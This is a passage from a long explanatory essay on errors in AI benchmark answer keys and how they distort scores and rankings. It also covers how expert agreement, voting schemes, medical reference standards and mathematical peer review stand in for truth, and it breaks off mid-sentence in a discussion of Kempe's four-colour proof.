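Let ρ be the share of questions with wrong reference answers, a the model's accuracy on the sound questions, and m the chance that it matches a wrong reference answer. Then

measured score = (1 − ρ)a + ρm

Suppose 15% of the questions have wrong reference answers (ρ) and models match those wrong answers 2% of the time (m). A model that answers every sound question correctly then scores 85.3%, with 85 points from the sound questions and 0.3 from matching wrong answers. Wrong reference answers also shrink the differences between models. Models with true accuracies of 90% and 85% score 76.8% and 72.55%, which reduces the gap between them from 5 points to 4.25.

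The ceiling matters most for the best models. A model with a true accuracy of 99% would score about 84.5%. Someone who took that score at face value would think the model failed on roughly one question in six, when it fails on one in 100. If a company had promised extra safeguards for any model that scored 90%, this model would not trigger them.

Wrong answers in a test's key can also make models look more reliable than they are, because people who know the key is flawed may blame it for whatever the best models still get wrong. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* reports that after parts of fifteen older benchmarks were cleaned up, some of the failures turned out to be real, and leading models of early 2025 still got school-level word problems wrong.

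The NYU essay treats the ceiling as a practical limit on interpreting benchmark scores. Experts agreed with the question's writer, or admitted a mistake of their own, on about 74% of the questions in GPQA's unfiltered set. The essay suggests that score differences between models on that set are still meaningful below 74%, but that gains above it would increasingly come from predicting question writers' mistakes.

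The intended answer can be clear even when the question is faulty. One GPQA question gave the "Kraus operators" of a quantum state, although these operators describe a process that changes a state, not the state itself. A physicist who got in touch after the release could still tell that the official answer was right from the mathematical conditions it had to meet. A faulty question like this lowers a capable model's score less than a wrong reference answer would.

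If ρ is 15%, the ceiling is 85%, and a model can score 90% only by matching at least a third of the wrong answers in the key. The key may have been in its training data, or the model may make the same mistakes as the authors. Or the auditors may have rejected too many answers, in which case ρ is lower than they thought.

### How two models can swap places

Defenders of a benchmark with a flawed key often argue that the errors affect every model equally, so the ranking is right even if the scores are too low. By the formula, this is true if m is the same for every model. The wrong answers then add the same small amount to every score, and the gaps between scores all shrink by the same proportion. The loss is fairly small when m is near zero, because a 1,000-question test with 150 wrong reference answers then compares models about as well as a sound test of 850 questions.

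But m need not be the same. Suppose again that ρ is 15%:

| | Accuracy on sound questions | Wrong answers matched | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 2% | 68.3% |
| Model B | 78% | 20% | 69.3% |

Model A is better at the subject, but model B comes out ahead by a point. At this error rate, the weaker model's advantage in matching wrong answers has to be more than 5.7 times its disadvantage on the sound questions, because the general condition for a swap is

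ρ × (difference in m) > (1 − ρ) × (difference in a)

So a two-point lead is vulnerable, but a ten-point lead is not very vulnerable. If 40% of the reference answers were wrong, a factor of 1.5 would be enough.

Leaked answers are the most obvious reason for a high m. A model that has memorised the key repeats its wrong answers, while a model that works out each problem loses marks wherever it is right and the key is wrong. The NYU essay's argument that scores below the ceiling are safe depends on models learning to answer the good questions before they learn to match the wrong answers to the bad ones, which doesn't hold for models that have memorised the key.

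Misunderstanding a question can also raise a model's score. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* describes an item from the safety benchmark AIR-Bench that asks, in heavy slang, for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird" (a woman) who runs a technology company. The item is supposed to test whether a model will write a negative stereotype. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds scored higher than models that understood it.

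The filter also makes comparisons between models unfair, even if every answer in the key is correct. By design, nearly every question in HLE is one that GPT-4o, o1 and the other models in the organisers' filter had already failed. The questions were not selected this way against any other model, so comparing the two groups exaggerates the lead of models outside the filter.

### GSM8K and FrontierMath

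*Fantastic Bugs* reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second-highest in the rankings on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, after researchers revised the benchmark.

*Fantastic Bugs* does not explain the move, so it is not proof that wrong reference answers change rankings. The paper puts the share of invalid questions at about 5% in one place and at 88 of 997, or nearly 9%, in another. Even if all of those questions had wrong answers, they could change the gap between two models by at most five to nine points. That could still be enough to move a model most of the way up the table, because the leading models had nearly perfect scores on GSM8K and small differences decided their order.

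The grader is a more likely cause. When reviewers checked the first 100 questions, they found about 30 invalid items, of which 28 had grading problems, one had an ambiguous question and one had a wrong reference answer. The grader took the last number in a response as the answer, so a model that finished by restating a figure from the question was marked wrong.

Grading faults like these affect models differently depending on how they write their answers. If the grader rejects a share g of a model's correct answers, the model's measured accuracy on sound questions falls from a to a(1 − g). Two models that both solve 97% of the problems would score about 96% and 87% if the grader rejected 1% of one model's correct answers and 10% of the other's. The GSM8K case is therefore good evidence that a faulty test can badly misrank a model, but weak evidence about wrong reference answers in particular.

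For FrontierMath, by contrast, Epoch AI reported that rankings stayed similar and all scores rose after it corrected or removed 42% of the problems.

Fixing faulty problems could raise scores a lot. Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% on the old version of Tiers 1–3, where about 43% of the problems turned out to need correction or removal. If the official answers to all of those problems had been impossible to match, the highest possible score would have been about 57%, and Gemini 3 Pro would have solved two thirds of the sound problems. The actual effect would be smaller if some of the faults left the answer unchanged.

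The formula predicts a roughly stable ranking for a benchmark of this kind. The answers are hard to guess and most of the problems are secret, so m should be close to zero for nearly every model. (OpenAI has access to a subset of the problems, so they are not equally secret for every model.) GSM8K, by contrast, is public, its scores were bunched together, and its grader was sensitive to style.

"Similar" rankings can still differ, and Epoch AI's newsletter does not give the number of models that changed places. The earlier corrections, in January 2026, helped some models more than others. Of the models that Epoch AI re-graded or re-ran, only GPT-5.2 Pro and one version of GPT-5.2 got both of the affected Tier 4 problems right. Tier 4 had 48 private problems, so each was worth about two percentage points, and these two models could have gained up to about four points on a model that solved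 neither. That is enough to reverse a close ranking, but it is within the normal margin of error for such a small test.

Wang and colleagues found larger effects in tests of AI agents. When they left out the tasks their auditor had flagged, the models' ranking changed and average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs to fix) and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks).

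Part of such a rise can be misleading, because removing tasks that models fail raises scores whether or not the tasks are faulty. In one of its two modes, the auditor could see the models' attempts and test results, which may have biased it toward flagging such tasks. But human reviewers sampled 25 major flags from SWE-bench Verified in that mode and fully confirmed 23, so most of the flagged tasks there probably were faulty.

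It is therefore reasonable to claim that errors leave rankings intact when the gaps are large, the test is private and the answers are hard to guess, but that claim is weak support for a one-point lead on a public test. Close rankings still have consequences. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* warns that developers use benchmark scores to allocate money and research effort, and may hold back a good model because a faulty benchmark lowered its score.

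### How to report scores on an imperfect key

A score should come with the benchmark's version number. FrontierMath Tier 4 had 50 problems until June 2026 and has had 43 since then, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Scores from May and July are therefore not comparable, even for the same model. Epoch AI keeps the old version on a separate page with a dated list of changes, including some unrelated to the answer key. In November 2025, for example, it gave models ten times as much text to work with on each problem and changed the version number.

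After a correction, models that were already tested need new scores. If the reference answer or the grader was wrong, the organisers can regrade the stored responses, but if they changed the question, they have to run the models again. In January, Epoch AI re-ran only the higher-scoring models, so the weaker ones lost a chance at one problem, which is tolerable when the aim is to compare the top models.

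*Every Benchmark Is Broken*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recommends treating benchmarks like open-source software. Anyone could report a fault or propose a correction, and models would need to repeat only the tasks that had changed. This suits public benchmarks, but outsiders cannot report mistakes in a private benchmark's questions, so its organisers have to find the faults themselves or show the questions to a few trusted reviewers.

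When experts still disagree about some items, organisers can publish one score that includes the disputed items and another that excludes them. Suppose a model matches 700 of 1,000 reference answers, including 10 of the 150 in dispute. It scores 70% on the whole set, 81% on the undisputed items and 7% on the disputed ones. If another model matched 40% of the disputed answers, that would be a reason to ask whether it had been exposed to the answer key.

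The list of disputed items should not depend on which questions the models failed. Otherwise the second score will be too high, because the organisers will have looked for faults only where the models lost marks.

Finally, the estimated error rate of the answer key should appear beside the score. The margins usually given with benchmark scores don't account for errors in the key. For example, Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro's score on the old Tier 4 as 19% (±6%). The 6% reflects the small number of problems and would have been about the same with a perfect key.

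For a large benchmark, uncertainty about the answer key can be larger than sampling error. A model that scores 70% on HLE's 2,500 questions has a 95% margin of sampling error of about two points either way. The plausible range for the organisers' disagreement rate is 11% to 20%. If that share of the reference answers is wrong and the model matches none of the wrong ones, its accuracy on the sound questions is between 79% and 88%.

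Some benchmarks already include such an estimate. Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*, put an upper limit of 1.7% on the risk of fabricated content in their 57,750 model-generated engineering items. They based it partly on agreement among leading models from different companies, so the 1.7% would not include mistakes those models share. An estimate from experts who solve a random sample without seeing the key would be more convincing, even with only a few hundred questions.

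For an outside opinion, readers can also consult Benchmark Reviews, an auditing project Epoch AI launched in October 2026 to provide consistent information about the quality of AI benchmarks.

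## Can agreement among experts stand in for truth?

When nobody can look up the answer to a question, the usual substitute is to ask a second expert and see whether the two agree. David Rein and colleagues used this method for GPQA, their 2023 set of biology, physics and chemistry questions, and published how often the experts' answers differed from the answer key.

### How GPQA tested its questions

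Someone who had a PhD in the field, or was studying for one, wrote each GPQA question with four possible answers and an explanation of the correct one. An expert in the same field answered the question, then read the official answer and explanation and gave feedback. The writer could revise the question before a second expert answered it. Finally, three non-experts, who were specialists in other fields, attempted it and could search the web freely.

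The organisers paid bonuses at each step. Experts and non-experts earned more for answering correctly. Writers earned more when the experts agreed with them, which rewarded questions with an objective answer, and more again when the non-experts failed, which rewarded difficulty. (The organisers wanted questions that outsiders couldn't answer because they had in mind research on supervising AI systems that know more than people do.)

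The experts chose the official answer 65% of the time. The non-experts chose it 34% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The organisers then read what the experts had written after seeing the explanations. In about a quarter of the cases where an expert had disagreed with the writer, the expert admitted or described their own mistake. Counting those cases as agreement adds about 9 points (a quarter of the remaining 35%) and raises the rate to 74%.

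### What the other 26% means

Some of the remaining 26% of questions surely had a wrong reference answer or more than one defensible answer. On others, the expert may have been wrong without noticing, or may have seen the mistake and not written it down, so the share of bad questions could be lower than 26%. It could also be higher, because an expert who makes the same mistake as the question writer will agree with a wrong reference answer, and one who guesses among four options will match it a quarter of the time.

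The 74% also depends on post-hoc agreement, which an expert gives after seeing the official answer and the explanation for it. A validator who spent 15 minutes on a question has good reason to defer to a writer who spent longer, and a fluent explanation can hide a bad step. After reading the explanation for the question about Kraus operators, the first expert to attempt it blamed their own carelessness and praised the question. The second expert pointed out that the wording was wrong. The official answer was right, so the first expert was correct to concede, but their agreement did not verify the question.

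GPQA Diamond, the hardest and cleanest subset of GPQA, provides the best evidence on how often the disagreeing experts were wrong. At most one of three non-experts answered each of its 198 questions correctly, while either both experts did, or one did and the other made a demonstrable mistake. For *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI recruited new experts with PhDs to answer these questions. They scored just under 70%, according to a news report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. The new experts therefore disagreed with the answer key nearly a third of the time, even on questions selected for expert agreement.

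Most of those disagreements were probably the experts' mistakes. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page listed a top score of 95.45% in September 2026, and models from five companies scored above 93%. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page puts GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. If 30% of the reference answers were wrong, a model could reach 95% only by matching at least five in six of the wrong ones. The questions have been public since 2023, so memorisation could explain part of the high scores, but it is unlikely to explain most of them.

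An expert's failure to reproduce an answer is therefore fairly weak evidence against it. This applies less to the questions that the organisers left out of Diamond because the experts disagreed, where the share of bad ones must be higher. (Artificial Analysis gives 65% and 34% as the human scores on Diamond, but those figures are for the whole collection.)

### What adding experts buys

If one expert is unreliable, a benchmark's organisers can ask several and take the majority answer. Suppose that three experts answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right, or if exactly two are:

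0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

Now suppose that on half the questions the three experts share one judgement, perhaps because they all learned the subject from the same textbook. On those questions their three votes are worth one, and the majority is right only 70% of the time. The overall figure is the average of 70% and 78.4%, or about 74%. Half of the benefit has gone, and adding more experts does not bring it back:

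| Experts | Majority right, if independent | Majority right, if they share a judgement half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 74.2% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 76.8% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 80.1% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 85% |

Shared judgement reduces the accuracy of unanimous answers even more. When three independent experts all agree, they are right about 93% of the time, because they seldom make the same mistake by chance. If they share a judgement half the time, they agree unanimously more often, but their unanimous answers are right only 76% of the time.

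Majority voting is less accurate than asking a single expert when each expert is more likely to be wrong than right. If three experts independently answer a yes-or-no question, each with a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right only 35% of the time. This can easily happen with questions at the edge of a field, because the specialists a benchmark can recruit may know the standard result but not a recent exception to it. With more than two possible answers, voting can still work when each expert is right less than half the time, as long as the wrong votes are spread across several answers, but it fails when they concentrate on one common mistake.

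### Measuring agreement and weighting experts

Raw agreement can look impressive for trivial reasons. If two reviewers each approve 90% of a benchmark's items at random, they will agree on 82% of them (81% that both approve and 1% that both reject). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two reviewers agree on 85% of the items when chance alone would produce 82%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports a real case, using a version of kappa for more than two raters. Three AI models sorted a set of marking criteria into types and agreed 80% of the time. Because most criteria were of one type, chance alone would have produced 65% agreement,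 so kappa was only 0.43.

Kappa still measures only agreement. Two reviewers who rely on the same mistaken textbook have a kappa of 1.

A more ambitious approach is to estimate how good each expert is and weight their votes accordingly. The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the standard method in 1979. It treats the true answers as unknown and gives each expert an error table of how often they give each response for each possible true answer. A doctor's table might show that they diagnose a disease in 90% of patients who have it and 20% of those who don't.

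Neither the true answers nor the tables are known at the start, so the method estimates them in turn:

1. Take the majority vote on each item as a first guess at the true answers.
2. Compare each rater's responses with those guesses, and fill in the rater's error table.
3. Use the tables to recalculate how probable each possible answer is for each item, giving more weight to the raters who seem more reliable.
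4. Refill the tables using the new probabilities, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, the probability of an answer is proportional to how common that answer is overall, multiplied by each rater's chance of responding as they did if that answer were true. Suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally common, and that expert A is right 90% of the time and experts B and C 60%. A says yes, and the other two say no. The product is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 for yes and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 for no. Yes is therefore four times as likely as no, even though two of the three experts said no.

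This works if the experts' errors are independent given the true answer. Suppose instead that B and C use the same textbook, always give the same answer, and are right 60% of the time. A agrees with them on 58% of the questions: 54% where all three are right and 4% where all three are wrong. Independent raters who made many mistakes would often contradict each other, so under the method's assumptions, the perfect match between B and C implies that they are excellent. The estimates that fit the data exactly are 100% accuracy for B and C and 58% for A. The method then records B and C's answers as the truth and is wrong on 40% of the questions, whereas trusting A would have been wrong on 10%.

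The error tables are also hard to use in practice. They require many responses from the same raters, but a benchmark of expert questions usually has two or three reviewers per item, and different ones for each subfield. A full table also makes little sense for multiple-choice questions, because option B in one question is unrelated to option B in the next. Organisers would normally have to settle for one accuracy figure per expert.

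### Imperfect standards in medicine

Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades, because they judge new diagnostic tests against older ones that also make mistakes. *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* (Lim, Wannapinij and colleagues, 2013) shows how this can make a good test look worse than it is. Suppose 100 of 200 people have a disease. The established test finds 80 of them, the new test finds 95, and neither gives any false alarms. The established test clears 120 people, of whom 20 are ill, and the new test detects 19 of those 20. Anyone who treats the established test as the truth will count those 19 as false alarms and conclude that the new test clears only 101 of the 120 people it counts as healthy, or 84%. An AI model loses marks in the same way when it answers correctly but the answer key is wrong.

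Doctors in Thailand diagnosed melioidosis, a serious bacterial infection, by growing the bacterium from patients' samples. Measured against that standard, a blood test called ELISA correctly cleared only 73% of people without the disease, and researchers discarded it. Lim and colleagues reanalysed data on 320 patients with latent class analysis, which applies the idea behind the Dawid–Skene method to tests instead of raters. They estimated that growing the bacterium detects only about 62% of cases, and that ELISA correctly clears about 95% of people without the disease.

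The reanalysis needed outside knowledge. Two tests on one group of patients give four combinations of results, but only three independent numbers, because the shares add up to 100%. The five unknowns are how common the disease is and two error rates for each test. A third test brings both counts to seven, which is just enough if the errors are independent. Allowing for shared errors adds more unknowns. Lim and colleagues were able to allow for related errors among the blood tests partly because they assumed that growing the bacterium never gives a false positive. This assumption is biologically plausible and removed one unknown.

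Tests often share errors. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that different tests may measure the same substance in the blood, or may all work less well on mild cases. Similarly, experts are probably all more likely to fail on the same difficult questions. However, the simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* suggest that wrongly assuming independence biases the estimates but is still much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth. The example of the shared textbook is an extreme case of shared error.

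When no test is good enough, researchers often ask a panel of doctors to settle each diagnosis. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 such studies. Of the 63 that gave the size of the panel, 47 used only two or three members. Most panels decided together in a meeting, and *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* warns that strong personalities can have a large influence in such meetings. Only 29 of the 81 studies mentioned how the panel handled disagreements, and 83% left out key information about the method.

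Panel members may also give too much weight to the test they are judging if they see its result before they decide. The test then looks more accurate than it is. Hiding the result prevents this but may deprive the panel of useful evidence. Two of the studies found a good compromise, in which the panel made one diagnosis without the result and another after seeing it. GPQA did much the same with the writers' explanations, which is why it can report both 65% and 74%. If a benchmark reports only the second kind of figure, readers cannot tell how much of the agreement came from persuasion.

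### Why physicians disagree about AI answers

According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for marking responses in HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. Physicians also judged whether responses met some of the criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed about 61,000 of those judgements and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

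Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation left out relevant information or was unclearly worded. Where a separate group of physicians had judged the medicine itself ambiguous, the rate was 13.4%, almost the same as the 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. A few harsh or lenient individuals did not account for the disagreement either, since differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians hardly changed the disagreement rate.

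Physicians can agree that a question is open, and can then agree on whether a response makes that clear. They have more trouble agreeing when each has to fill in missing facts about the patient. Auditors have found similar problems in other benchmarks, where many disputes arise because the question leaves something out. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in physicians' disagreement, and most of the rest remains unexplained.

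Some disagreement among experts may be plain inconsistency. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies they had earlier classed as atypical, a borderline category, and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Nearly every HealthBench case had just two physicians, and none of them judged the same case twice, so nobody can tell lasting differences of opinion from judgements that would change on another day.

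How much physicians agree with each other also limits what their agreement with a machine can show. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated OpenAI's check on 3,000 examples and found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more (0.707, where 1 is perfect agreement) than they agreed with one another (0.681). GPT-4.1 may therefore be a reasonable substitute for a typical physician, but the comparison can't show which physician is right when two disagree.

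### Testing experts with planted claims

Outside information about some of the answers can break this circle. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) obtained it by hiding claims of known status among those they asked experts to check.

The experts were PhD students with first-author publications in fields such as control theory and public health. Each wrote six research questions in their own specialty, AI agents wrote a long report on each question, and the expert picked the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The test set has 15 reports, so the results seem to come from five people. The experts checked 621 claims against the scientific literature, including 143 that Huang and colleagues had planted as hidden tests. Huang and colleagues had made 120 of these false by altering real sentences, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification.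 The other 23 were narrow claims that the researchers had confirmed against the cited source. The experts knew about the hidden tests and had to pass them to receive full pay.

Working alone, they judged 60.8% of the planted claims correctly, or 87 of 143.

That is a poor result, but it is not an estimate of how often experts are right about ordinary claims. Most of the planted claims were false, so someone who rejected every one without reading it would have scored 84%, whereas only 27% of the other test claims turned out to be unsupported. The result is more informative as a measure of how many errors the experts caught. They caught between 64 of the 120 planted errors (53%), if they got all 23 true claims right, and 87 (73%), if they got none of the true claims right. An audit by reviewers like these would miss at least a quarter of errors of this kind.

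Huang and colleagues then changed the experts' task. An AI agent checked the same claims, and where its verdict differed from the recorded one, it supplied evidence. The expert compared the two cases and changed the record only if the agent's was stronger. The experts did not know how good the agent was, and the instructions warned them that both sides made mistakes. In the first round, the planted claims came out as follows:

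| Who was right beforehand | Claims | Expert right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 64 | 64 |
| Only the agent | 40 | 32 |
| Only the expert | 23 | 19 |
| Neither | 16 | 0 |
| Total | 143 | 115 |

The experts ended up right on 80.4% of the claims, compared with 60.8% on their own and 72.7% for the agent. They accepted most of the good corrections and resisted most of the bad ones, but in 4 of 23 cases an incorrect argument from the agent led them to abandon a correct verdict. This directly measures the danger in GPQA's post-hoc agreement, although an AI agent's argument may be more or less persuasive than a colleague's.

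After two more rounds with stronger agents, the experts' accuracy reached 90.9%. These later rounds took fairly little time because the experts looked only at disputed claims. The first, unaided round took about two thirds of their total time, and the three audits together took the other third.

The experiment had no comparison group of experts who rechecked the claims without an agent, so some of the improvement may have come from rechecking alone. But in the first round, the experts corrected 32 mistakes where the agent was right and none where it was wrong, which suggests that the agent's evidence caused most of the improvement.

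The bottom row of results is the most worrying for anyone who relies on agreement. When the expert and the agent were both wrong, there was usually no dispute to prompt another look, and the error remained until a better agent challenged it. A similar problem arises in some medical studies that compare a new test with an imperfect standard and run a third test only when the two disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* advises against this because it gives biased estimates. Organisers who audit only disputed answers should also check a random sample of the undisputed ones.

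### When experts go on disagreeing

One response to persistent disagreement is that there is no correct answer to record. If qualified people have seen the same evidence and still differ, a benchmark that picks one side only tests whether a model agrees with that side. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest keeping the full distribution of verdicts, so that a model that agrees with a minority of physicians isn't simply marked wrong. This is sensible when the question is partly about values, such as how cautious a doctor should be.

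Expert agreement is a much less convincing stand-in for truth on factual questions, because a minority can be right, as the Dubna team was about element 118. Huang and colleagues found a dispute with a fairly clear answer in SciFact, an older set of scientific claims. SciFact's answer key marks the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer as true, based on a Swedish study that found no convincing link. But in that study, women with a particular mutation in the gene had about twice the odds of cancer, with a margin of error running from almost no effect to a fivefold increase. The study was too small to rule out a link, and geneticists now treat CHEK2 as a breast cancer risk gene.

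It is hard to tell a better-informed dissenter from a mistaken one. When three independent experts who are each right 70% of the time split two to one on a yes-or-no question, the dissenter is right in 30% of cases. That is often enough to take the dissent seriously, but not to accept it without further reason. If the dissenter is known to be right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the dissenter is right in 80% of such splits.

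Organisers rarely have such track records, so they need to look at why the experts disagree. A dissenter who is right can often produce something the others can check, such as a paper, a calculation or a counterexample. If the others accept it after checking, the answer belongs in the key, even though most of them first voted against it. If the dispute is about an unstated assumption, both sides may be right, and the question needs rewriting. Some disputes will survive both steps, and organisers should mark those items as unresolved on the available evidence, which does not imply that the questions have no answer.

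This kind of adjudication needs someone who can follow both sides, and in narrow subjects there may be nobody. In a pilot for DeepFact, Huang and colleagues found that a specialist in training language models by trial and error was slower and less accurate at checking a report on a closely related topic, language models that look up documents. Second reviewers who knew less about the topic often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the answers more accurate. Where only one person understands a question, a second reviewer's agreement adds little, and it would be more honest to record that the answer rests on one expert's word.

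## How reliable are mathematical proofs that have passed peer review?

Reference answers should be easiest to check in mathematics, because a proof should contain everything a reader needs to confirm its conclusion. By contrast, someone who doubts that snakeflies eat nectar has to look for a paper that may not exist. Question writers rely on proofs being checkable when they build a solution from published theorems. If one of those theorems is false, the answer may be wrong even though the question writer made no mistake.

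### What referees check

A mathematics journal editor asks an expert, called a referee, to assess a submitted paper. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) describes this process using interviews with 87 editors and eight people who work for publishers, and about 100 referees' reports. Editors usually ask only one person to check correctness, because checking takes so long that a second report seems wasteful. The interviewees estimated that an average paper takes eight to ten hours, and some had spent 50 hours or more on a difficult one. Referees in other disciplines typically take two to six hours.

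Referees seldom read a proof line by line. They work out its overall structure, then check the steps they know from their own research must be difficult. They also look closely at anything suspicious, such as a result that seems too strong for the methods used or a sudden drop in detail. They skip what looks routine. One interviewee found the first part of a 34-page paper excellent and simply believed the second part.

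This is a sensible way to spend ten hours, but a referee who works this way is likely to miss a mistake in a step that looks routine to both the referee and the author. The interviewees said that referees rarely find an error that invalidates a result. More often they find a gap, meaning a step they can't follow, and ask the author to explain it, which the author can usually do.

Occasionally the gap hides a real error, as it did in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Two referees spent a whole summer on part of it and sent Wiles questions by email every day. Wiles answered them easily until one of the referees, Nick Katz, asked about a step that turned out to contain a fundamental flaw. Katz had earlier attended Wiles's lectures on the proof without noticing it. (Wiles later repaired the proof with Richard Taylor.)

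Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, sent a questionnaire to 27 journal editors and received 13 replies. Six editors thought a referee should check every proof in detail, and five thought that checking some of them was enough. On average, the editors estimated that 52% of referees did a good job of checking correctness. The estimate was 61% among editors of top journals and about 43% among editors of mid-level ones. These are the opinions of a few people, but editors have little reason to underrate their own referees.

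Geist and colleagues also found that referees in mathematical fields agree unusually often. At one mathematics conference, kappa for the referees' recommendations was 0.78. It ranged from 0.20 to 0.56 at seven conferences in theoretical computer science, and averaged only 0.13 across two neuroscience journals and two information science conferences. But the referees were recommending whether to accept a paper, which depends on its interest and novelty as well as its correctness. Conference referees may also submit reports admitting that they did not check the details. Their high agreement is therefore weak evidence that the proofs are correct.

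An author's reputation influences how closely referees check a proof. *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, by Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, describes a survey of 54 referees in which 39% agreed that they were often very confident in a submitted proof because they trusted its author, and 41% disagreed. Readers then trust the referees. In another survey, 72% of 118 mathematicians said it was not uncommon for them to believe a proof because a journal had published it. Some of that confidence comes from the author's reputation, without anyone having read the whole proof.

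### Do mathematicians agree about what is valid?

Even a referee who reads every line has to decide whether each step is justified. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, gave 109 research mathematicians an argument from undergraduate calculus meant to prove that the integral of 1/x is ln(x) + c. The mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether it was valid. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians did, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Most of those who had accepted the argument did not change their minds after the researchers showed them an objection that other mathematicians had raised.

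Two smaller studies had produced similar results with short proofs in elementary number theory. The two mathematicians who chose the proofs considered one plainly valid and another plainly invalid. Of the 20 mathematicians who judged them, 14 accepted the first and only 12 rejected the second.

Inglis and colleagues concluded that mathematicians have no single standard of validity. Giaquinto (2016), in *Mathematical proof*, argued that the data do not support a conclusion that strong, and later evidence favors Giaquinto's view. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. According to Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), more than 98% agreed about each of the three that used ordinary methods. They disagreed about a proof that relied on a computer, which 62% accepted, and one that relied on a picture,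 which 39% accepted. Mathematicians are also good at spotting blatant errors. In an experiment described in *Mathematical Proofs 101* (2018), all the mathematicians identified the arguments with clear mistakes as invalid, while undergraduates did so about half the time.

Mathematicians mostly agree about ordinary proofs and obvious mistakes, but they differ over how much justification a doubtful step needs. This disagreement matters a great deal if a benchmark tests whether an argument is valid, and less if it tests only the final answer. The calculus formula, for example, is standard in textbooks, so its reference answer would be correct whichever mathematicians were right about the argument.

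### How many published proofs are wrong?

Nobody has a sound overall error rate for the mathematical literature. Mathematicians often repeat a partly joking remark by a former editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, a journal that summarises published papers, that half of all mathematics papers are flawed. In 1935 Maurice Lecat published a catalogue of about 500 errors by 330 mathematicians. It shows that good mathematicians make mistakes, but calculating an error rate would also require a count of correct results.

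The most useful figures come from 84 reviews that George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley and an unusually careful reader, wrote for *Mathematical Reviews*. In *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, Lamport (2022) judged that 28 of them (33%) reported a serious error in a proof or result. In 11 of the 84 (13%), a result itself was wrong.

It is easy to confuse the share of published papers that contain incorrect theorems with the share that contain incorrect proofs or theorems. The computer scientist Lamport told audiences for years that about a third of papers contained incorrect theorems, when the evidence was about incorrect proofs or theorems. He apologised for the mistake in *Errors in Proofs* (2019).

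Both figures are shaky because they cover one reviewer's reading, mostly in one branch of algebra, and the papers were not a random sample. Lamport also had to judge from the reviews which errors were serious. Lamport finds it reassuring that two counts of the first 51 reviews, made about 25 years apart, both came to 17 errors, but in the second count Lamport decided a borderline case in the way that matched the first. Bergman may also have missed some errors, so the true rate for these papers could be higher than the observed one, as with the second reviewers of FrontierMath.

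Published corrections would seem to offer a larger and more objective sample. Joseph Grcar compared them across disciplines in 2013 and, in the summary by Weber and colleagues, found mathematics papers no less likely than others to have errors. But a correction appears only after several things have happened:

share of papers corrected = share with errors × share of those errors noticed × share of noticed errors that lead to a published correction

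Suppose a third of papers have errors, readers notice a fifth of those errors, and a quarter of the noticed errors lead to a correction. Then only about 1.7% of papers will have a published correction. The same rate could come from a literature with far fewer errors and more attentive readers.

The last two shares are probably low. Many papers have few readers, and a reader who finds a mistake may just avoid the result or tell the author privately. Authors gain little from advertising their errors. In *More Wrong Things I Said in Papers*, Aaronson recalls reporting four substantive mistakes in one blog post because that was easier than submitting separate corrections to journals. Journals can also hinder corrections. In *Reliable Research Literature*, a letter to the American Mathematical Society's *Notices*, Cain (2007) accused some good journals of ignoring reports of serious errors or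 obstructing significant corrections.

### Errors that readers missed for years

A short argument about a famous problem can mislead its readers. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a flawed proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries with a common border always differ. Mathematicians accepted his proof of this four-colour theorem for eleven years.

Kempe knew that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. The plan was to set that country aside, colour the rest of the map, and then put the country back. This is easy unless its neighbours already use all four colours, in which case one colour has to be freed:

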